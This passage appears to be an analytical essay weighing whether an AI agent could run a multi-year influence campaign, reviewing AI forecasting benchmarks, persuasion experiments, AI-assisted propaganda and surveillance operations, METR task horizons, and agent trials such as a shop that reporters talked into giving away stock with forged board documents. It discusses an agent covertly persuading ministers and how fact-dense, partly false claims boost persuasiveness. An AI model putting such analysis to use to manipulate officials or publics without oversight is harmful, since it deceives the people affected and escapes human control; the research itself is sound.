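The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical estimate of how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the human runners left two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.039 for superforecasters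 on market questions that spring, against 0.059 for the best AI system. These scores count the squared error only once, so 0.039 corresponds to being 96% confident and right 96% of the time, and 0.059 to being 94% confident and right 94% of the time.

Market questions also come with the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price they were given, so a system could do very well by copying it. An agent advising a closed state's health ministry would have no such price.

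On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions ranged from the price of oil to the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such wins to "exhibition results".

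These tests cover much less time than a ten-year campaign:

| Test | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| Tetlock's original study | Mostly 1 to 5 years |
| IARPA tournament | Mostly 1 month to 1 year |
| ForecastBench, Cassi's result in July 2026 | Under 3 months, if its label (10 May 2026) gives the date of its forecasts |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Up to 4 months |

One forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, thinks humans still have an advantage over AI in forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

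To estimate what difference a programme would make, the campaign would also need answers to "if" questions, such as how much stunting to expect if the ministry adopts the programme. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

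A correct answer to an "if" question can still mislead people about what a policy does. Governments may introduce feeding programmes after bad harvests, so a forecaster could correctly predict more stunting in countries that adopt one, even if the programme itself reduces stunting. An AI system could try to separate the programme's effect from that of the harvest by considering thousands of combinations of harvests, budgets and policies, but nobody has shown how well that works. The institute plans to test this approach in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

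The clearest benefit of AI forecasting so far is its low price. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. The campaign could afford a new forecast for every district every week, but so could a human organisation with the same budget. Cheap forecasts therefore add little to the agent's advantage in ability unless its own forecasts are much better than those on sale.

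### The Stasi in 1989

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, probably knew more about its own population than any other government agency of its time. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and about 180,000 informers, together roughly one in sixty of the country's 16.4 million people. It opened letters, tapped telephones and had informers inside most opposition groups.

That June, the Stasi counted about 160 such groups with some 2,500 active members. At a meeting on 31 August, the minister, Erich Mielke, asked whether another uprising like the one of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it wasn't. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces, heavily outnumbered, let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and in January protesters occupied the Stasi's headquarters.

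Few of the marchers could have belonged to the groups on the Stasi's list, and many of the others had hidden what they thought. But the Stasi had reported widespread anger about shortages and travel restrictions, and the party leader, Erich Honecker, later said he had paid little attention because the reports resembled Western news coverage.

The Stasi could not control other causes, even if it knew about them. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September, which let thousands of East Germans escape to the West, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save the government.

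The Stasi is an extreme case. Its files helped it keep the opposition small for decades, even though it failed in 1989. An agent reading them without fear of its superiors might have seen the danger a year earlier. To save the government, the agent would also have needed a policy that could satisfy people who wanted to leave, and a leader willing to adopt it.

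## Experiments in which AI systems persuade people

Researchers have tested persuasion by AI systems more directly than any other step of an influence campaign. In a typical experiment, volunteers rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system that argues for one side, and rate it again. A control group chats about something non-political.

### AI systems against expert humans

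The best comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants discussed ten British policy questions without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems were leading commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

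The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Some had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

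| Persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average. They won over 48% of the people who were initially opposed, while the groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%.

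For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

The researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It had been writing an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimate was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

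At equal length and speed, these AI systems were about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans, so the experiments are weaker evidence of an ability advantage than the headline result suggests. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep the human participants from using AI-generated text, but a competent organisation would give its staff a file of prepared answers to paste. And an adviser who briefs a minister aloud has to speak at a speed the minister can follow.

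### Many claims, some of them false

The researchers attribute the greater persuasiveness of longer, faster messages to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. On this scale, each doubling of the number of claims corresponds to the same gain in effect. Slowing the AI down reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and its effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims.

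But claim density can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, judging by how much they improved, while the slowed AI made 12. At 2.6 points for each doubling of claims, the AI should have beaten them by more than three points, but they tied. The debaters must have done something else that worked, perhaps choosing better claims.

Stronger evidence comes from an earlier, larger set of experiments that randomly assigned how the AI argued. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own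 moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

Instructing the models to supply facts also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot eventually runs out of good facts if it has to supply many.

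When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. An agent with plenty of true facts might therefore lose little persuasiveness by being honest. But honesty also did little to make a persuader seem honest. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

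Those participants had a few minutes and no staff to check the claims. A health ministry could check an adviser's 37 claims in an afternoon, and if it found that ten were false, it might not meet with the adviser again.

### What a more capable model adds

Nobody can yet test an agent that reasons much better than the best humans, but researchers can compare larger and smaller models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase in computing power would add about 9.5 points. The trend may not continue, and computing power is only a rough measure of ability.

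Other differences mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. A small model that anyone can download rose from about six points to nine when a second model selected the most promising of several replies. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a human organisation with a modest budget could also have a very persuasive AI system.

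Personalisation helped surprisingly little. Giving models information about a person's views and background added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is evidence against part of Kastner's scenario, in which an AI system gains influence by adapting its nudges to each individual. But the experiments used basic personal details and stated opinions, so they didn't test what an agent could do if it knew more about someone, for example that a particular minister wanted his son promoted.

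Researchers disagree about how much conversation itself adds to persuasion. In the British experiments, talking to an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same system had written. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate, testing 5,198 participants on the subject of immigration. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the video, either immediately or five weeks later. That matters in a closed state, where someone can smuggle in a video but most people can't reach a chatbot.

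### Voters before three elections

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a party. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot argued for one of the main candidates before a national election. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans in 2024 and ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025.

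Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. Rand, who also worked on this study, said that about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in the other two countries reported changing how they intended to vote (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

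Even the American effect is large compared with the near-zero average effect of canvassing and advertising in general elections. But the comparison is unfair to human campaigns, because canvassers have to find people who are at home and willing to listen, while everyone in the experiment had agreed to a conversation of about six minutes. On the other hand, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded than in ordinary life.

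The most likely reason Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans is that Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump and Harris, but the experiments didn't test this. If that is the reason, a chatbot might also move people further in a closed state, where they have heard little against the ruler.

### Getting people to act

A campaign needs people to act, and whether they agree with it may be a poor guide to whether they will act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points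 in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. The second experiment used different models and strategies and some different petitions, so its larger effect doesn't show that AI systems became more persuasive in the six months between the experiments.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation by chance. By the standard formula, the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

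Other results from the same experiments support the same conclusion. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

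This suggests that an agent should spend its time on officials who already want better child nutrition but have done nothing about it. It could help one of them draft an order and choose a day to submit it. But the British supporters' reason for not signing was probably that nobody had asked them. An official in a police state may have done nothing because he is afraid, and a plan for submitting the order won't remove that fear.

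Persuading people to give away money is a slightly harder test. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with expert humans, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while conversations with canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors. The gap is large, but canvassers are used to talking to donors rather than typing, and the AI had instructions based on earlier research into what makes people act.

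### After ten months

Most of the persuasion didn't last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from all four experiments again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on policy questions rated the same statements a median of ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
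| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About one-seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI was still ahead by only 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

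The researchers preregistered the original experiments, publishing their plans before they collected data. They did not preregister the follow-up, so they had more freedom to choose what to measure and report. This is a reason for some caution about the 1.9 points, especially because the interval comes close to zero. It is less of a reason to doubt the decline, which is very large and makes the original result less impressive. The researchers also used the same statistical methods as before, and people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

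Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was no smaller after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found no decline over two weeks, in an experiment where some of the 400 participants talked to an AI system that encouraged them to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. After a month, however, only 36% to 42% of the original effect on political opinions remained in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and about a third of the American effect remained in the election study.

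The political results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 40% of the effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months ($0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$). The share measured in the follow-up was over a thousand times larger. The studies used different participants and issues, so the comparison is rough, but a small part of the change may last for years.

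The best time for a campaign to persuade someone is just before they make a decision. An agent that talks to the health minister on the morning he signs the budget could get the full effect, but if it had convinced him a year earlier, it would have to persuade him again almost from scratch.

### One conversation with a tenth of the country

How much could such conversations change national opinion? Suppose that 10% of adults each have one conversation with an AI system, that the effect on them is the same as in the experiments, and that they influence nobody else. Ten months later, the average shift across the whole country would be

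$$0.10 \times 1.9 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}.$$

Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives a shift of 0.04 to 0.33 points. In the election experiments, about one person in ten changed their voting intention when the shift was ten points. At that rate, a shift of 0.2 points would mean about two people in every thousand changing theirs. If all the conversations took place in the days before a referendum, the shift would be about 1.3 points. That would be enough to decide a close vote, but a closed state doesn't hold votes that close.

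In a country with 20 million adults, this campaign would need two million 14-minute conversations, or about 467,000 hours. A human organisation could do the work in a year with about 290 full-time staff, but the agent could do it much more cheaply. If the staff were as persuasive as the humans in the experiments, the best estimate of their lasting effect would be 0.04 points.

The main difficulty would be getting two million people to take part. The researchers who ran all the large British experiments warn that people may not sit through long political conversations with an AI system without being paid. If only 1% of adults took part, the lasting shift would be 0.02 points. Doubling the number of people reached would increase the shift as much as doubling the effect of each conversation, and reach has much more room to grow, since it could in principle rise from 10% to 100%.

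### If conversations add up

A campaign that lasts for years could talk to the same people many times. Let $d$ be what each conversation adds as a fraction of what the previous one added. After $n$ conversations, the lasting effect on each person is

$$1.9 \times (1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}).$$

With 12 conversations each, the answer depends almost entirely on $d$:

| What each further conversation adds | Lasting shift among people reached | National shift if 10% take part |
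|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Half as much as the one before | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 90% as much as the one before | 13.6 points | 1.4 points |
| As much as the one before | 22.8 points | 2.3 points |

Nobody has measured $d$. It could be low, because the agent would use its best arguments first and the most persuadable people would already have changed their minds. It could also be high if people come to trust an adviser who has been useful, or if each conversation reminds them of what they had forgotten. On the most favourable assumption in the table, talking with each person for less than three hours would produce a lasting shift larger than the immediate effect of any single conversation in the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

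*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected data from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same subject with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Repeated conversations are relevant to the question of influence over years, but the study can't settle it because it compares four AI models and has no control group of people who had no such conversations. It also asked participants how far they felt their opinions had changed, which may differ from how far they did change.

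The study does show that many people drop out, though. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and registrants averaged about two each. If a national campaign planned 12 conversations per person but people stayed half as long as it hoped, even the estimate in the most favourable row of the table would fall from 2.3 points to about 1.1.

### Ministers and closed states

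The main experiments took place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, all democracies. The participants were volunteers who typed messages to a stranger and risked at most a few pounds or a place on a mailing list. None of the experiments was designed to persuade rulers or ministers, so applying the results to leaders requires guessing how leaders differ from ordinary volunteers.

Distrust of a foreign source is one possible difference. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed either government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o. Some were told that the system was American and others that it was Chinese. The label made no difference to how much the system persuaded them. However, these participants did not risk arrest for agreeing with it. In a state that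 punishes contact with foreigners, the origin of a message matters even to someone who finds it convincing.

A minister also hears from people who disagree with the agent, whereas in the experiments usually nobody argued against the AI system. In a real ministry, the finance department would reply the next day, and a security officer might ask who had been talking to the minister. The experiments also provide little evidence of how persuasive the agent would be compared with someone the minister already knows and trusts, such as an old friend from the army.

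In some ways, leaders might be easier to influence than the public. A health minister who has asked for advice is already paying attention, and it is much harder to get the attention of two million citizens. The agent could also talk to the minister every week and quickly learn which arguments work. Researchers could test this with lower-ranking officials in a country that allowed it. They could give a random half of district health officers a monthly conversation with an AI adviser, give the rest the same time with a human one, and check after a year which clinics had changed how they advise mothers on feeding.

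## AI systems in politics and in long-running work

People in the persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation, and many were paid for it. Outside experiments, an AI system has to compete for attention. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better than material written by people. They note that getting content in front of an audience often costs more than producing it. People also have more to lose by changing their minds about something that affects their own lives, and they may hear from several sides.

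The evidence is patchy. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. The true share could be higher, because AI-written text is hard to recognise.

### Influence operations that used AI

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which look for covert campaigns among their own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that covers scams and hacking as well as propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, run by governments, state media, private firms and others.

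Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to Category Six. Content in Category Four has reached mainstream media. The examples below come from Anthropic and two OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

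| Operation | Scale | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | About 70 sites, at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia, run from Istanbul | About 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Fake think tank run from Russia | A website and accounts on five platforms | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
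| Content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Posts in several languages | Up to 150,000 views or more for one post | High 3 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Radio listeners and readers of local news | 4 |

The scale measures how far content travelled, not whether anyone changed their mind. The radio operation probably rates highest because it already had a station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. The AI system helped write the scripts but didn't attract the listeners.

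The Rybar case is close to an experiment on how much an account's audience affects a post's reach. A user asked ChatGPT for seven short posts in a single request, and six accounts on X each published one. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

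A large staff doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI also describes covert operations by Chinese law enforcement that appear to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One operation tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The videos investigators found had single-digit views, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108 views. The same organisation may have done more harm to individual dissidents by harassing them and getting their accounts restricted, which is intimidation rather than persuasion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported another Chinese-linked effort, which tried to stir up anger about data centres and electricity prices. The report also found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

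These reports probably miss the best-hidden operations. A company sees only what people do with its own models and mostly loses track of the material after publication. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian campaign. The text seemed to come from the Llama 3 and Mistral model families. Anyone can download many of these models and run them privately, and the developer can't ban someone who does.

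Independent studies suggest that AI mainly makes propaganda easier to produce. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website before and after it adopted AI, and found that it published more articles on more subjects without becoming less persuasive. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make or fight political content in India and Taiwan. They found that AI helped people work faster and in more languages, and that the Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because hiding it carried legal and reputational risks.

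A more capable agent might design a campaign that builds its own audience, for example by running a radio programme that parents find useful. That would take years, and a human organisation that already owned a popular station would start well ahead.

### Text conversations with American voters

Political campaigns can contact voters openly, so they avoid some difficulties of covert operations. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI system called Ashley to phone voters. Swenson (2023) reported in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that, in a test, Ashley described Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. Daniels lost her primary in April 2024.

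A candidate's win doesn't prove that the AI they used helped. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that Jason Palmer, a little-known candidate who relied heavily on AI avatars, beat Joe Biden in the 2024 Democratic primary in American Samoa. He won by 51 votes to 40, so a few families could have decided the result.

In the 2026 midterm campaigns, several firms sold AI systems that hold text conversations with voters. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) says it is hard to tell how many campaigns used them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one campaign that did, that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the system.

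In the American election experiment, about one participant in 25 reported changing how they intended to vote. If the same share of Parsi's 400 did so, all in his favour, he would gain 16 votes. To gain 1,000 votes, he would need 25,000 conversations and about 1.4 million texts, more texts than there are people in his district. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because people who answer a candidate's texts may already have strong opinions about him.

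Vector Political, a firm that runs such conversations, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. It also claims that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour. Nobody outside the firm has verified this, and a long conversation isn't evidence of a changed vote. At another firm, Convos, the system that talks to voters also scores each one's support from 0 to 100. Because the system is scoring its own conversations, the scores can't replace a comparison with voters the campaign didn't contact.

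If only 1.7% of adults took part in the national campaign imagined earlier, the lasting shift in opinion would be about 0.03 points instead of 0.2.

Parsi's campaign may have gained more from what it learned about voters. He phoned those the system had rated as strongly opposed to him and everyone who had expressed concern about the tool itself. An activist group in a closed state would also like to know who agrees with it, but a list of those people would be just as useful to the police.

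### Ministers who consult chatbots

Some leaders already ask AI systems for advice. In 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That same year, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used chatbots for a second opinion.

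Other governments have given AI systems a more formal role. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, planned to use AI to help write and amend its laws. That September, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" responsible for public procurement. These announcements show what the governments want to be seen doing, but officials may still make the important choices.

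These cases are good evidence that a capable agent could get some leaders to listen to it without a long struggle for access. But nobody has shown which decisions would have been different without the AI, so the evidence of influence is weak. Kyle's department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without an AI adviser, as in the proposed trial with district health officers.

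Governments have studied how much time AI saves their staff more than how it affects their decisions. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants who used Microsoft's AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence that the assistant made staff more productive. Neither result shows whether the advice to ministers improved.

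A chatbot also usually waits for a question, so a minister who asks only about podcasts won't hear about stunting from it. The agent would need permission to raise subjects itself, which a human adviser with a weekly appointment already has.

### AI models in closed states

Rulers of closed states have good reason to keep chatbots controlled by foreign companies away from their citizens. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar them from producing content that incites people to overthrow the government. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

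When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a popular chatbot in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. This finding comes from a rival government, but it fits what users could check for themselves.

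OpenAI also restricts access by not allowing people in Russia to use its models. It says the operators of the fake think tank got round this by disguising their location. An ordinary citizen might do the same, but at greater risk than someone who works for the state.

This kind of censorship needn't prevent a campaign against stunting. Advice on feeding a baby doesn't threaten the government, so an approved model could give it to millions of mothers. The agent would then need a domestic company or ministry as a partner, and the government could see every conversation. The alternative is to smuggle in a model that runs on a laptop without the internet. This is technically possible, since outsiders have already retrained a published DeepSeek model to answer questions it used to avoid. In North Korea, however, the laptop's owner might face the same penalties as someone with a foreign film.

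AI also helps governments watch people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Anthropic's models for surveillance. In Mali, one consultant built a system that collected data from mobile phone companies and compiled dossiers on people. A Chinese intelligence office dealing with religion replaced many teams of analysts with one office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* that AI is making such work cheaper but hasn't changed whom governments target.

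Cheaper surveillance could greatly weaken a campaign that relies on local contacts. The agent might be more capable than the police's AI system, but the police have access to phone records that can help them find its contacts. If a network loses 10% of its members a year and can't replace them, 48% remain in year seven, the stunting campaign's policy deadline. If better policing raises the annual loss to 20%, only 21% remain.

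### How long a task AI systems can finish

In most of these cases, people set the aims and AI systems did part of the work. To run a whole campaign, a system would have to pursue a goal for years. The best-known measure of progress toward this comes from the research organisation METR, which gives AI models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

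Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for the last estimate is wide, at 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

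A success rate of 50% is too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*).

It is tempting to extend the trend to a ten-year campaign. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. One person works about 20,000 hours in ten years, and going from 12 hours to 20,000 takes

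$$\log_2\frac{20{,}000}{12} \approx 10.7 \text{ doublings}.$$

At the same pace, that would take about 50 months, until spring 2030. The uncertainty about where Claude Opus 4.6 stands spans almost four doublings, or about 17 months.

This date doesn't predict when AI could run a political campaign, because the horizon measures how much human work a task contains, not how long a system can keep going. A model may finish 12 hours of human programming work in much less time, but it can't speed up a harvest or shorten a minister's term. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can check. Lee observes that real work often involves other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In a closed state, some of those people would also be trying to stop the campaign.

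Even inside software companies, progress on real work may be slower than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI systems complete there are far shorter than test results suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

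METR has compared AI agents with people on the same budget at speeding up the training of a small language model. This is close to a fair test of whether one is more able than the other. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best models were cheaper than people on small budgets, but people got more for their money above some level, at most about $3,300. The $2,500 and $3,300 figures are very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

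Anthropic's experience suggests that AI can speed up a long project without taking charge of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed the company's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI accounting for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's report.

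### Running a shop and a charity appeal

In a few trials, AI agents have run real projects for weeks. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts.

Newer models with better record-keeping tools did much better in a second phase later that year, and the shop mostly made a profit. But a version of the agent that *The Wall Street Journal* tried in its newsroom lost more than $1,000 after reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from an invented board of directors.

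A charity appeal is closer to an influence campaign. In the AI Village, a public project by the non-profit Sage, four AI agents spent about a month in spring 2025 raising money for charity. They chose the charity, set up a fundraising page and promoted it on social media, with suggestions from spectators. They raised about $2,000. A competent human fundraiser could probably have raised as much in far less time.

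All these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better. The trials still reveal a weakness that task horizons don't measure. An agent that works for months has to rely on its own notes and on what people tell it, and a false entry in those notes can mislead it long afterwards.

A campaign could consist of thousands of short jobs, such as drafting a briefing or checking clinic records, with people reviewing the overall plan. It might then not need one system that can complete a ten-year task. Anthropic found influence operations that already worked partly like this, reusing the same written instructions across hundreds of separate sessions. Human organisations also keep files so that work can continue when staff change. But someone has to notice when the files are wrong, including when they have been forged, and a security ministry has far more practice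 than a newsroom at forging documents.
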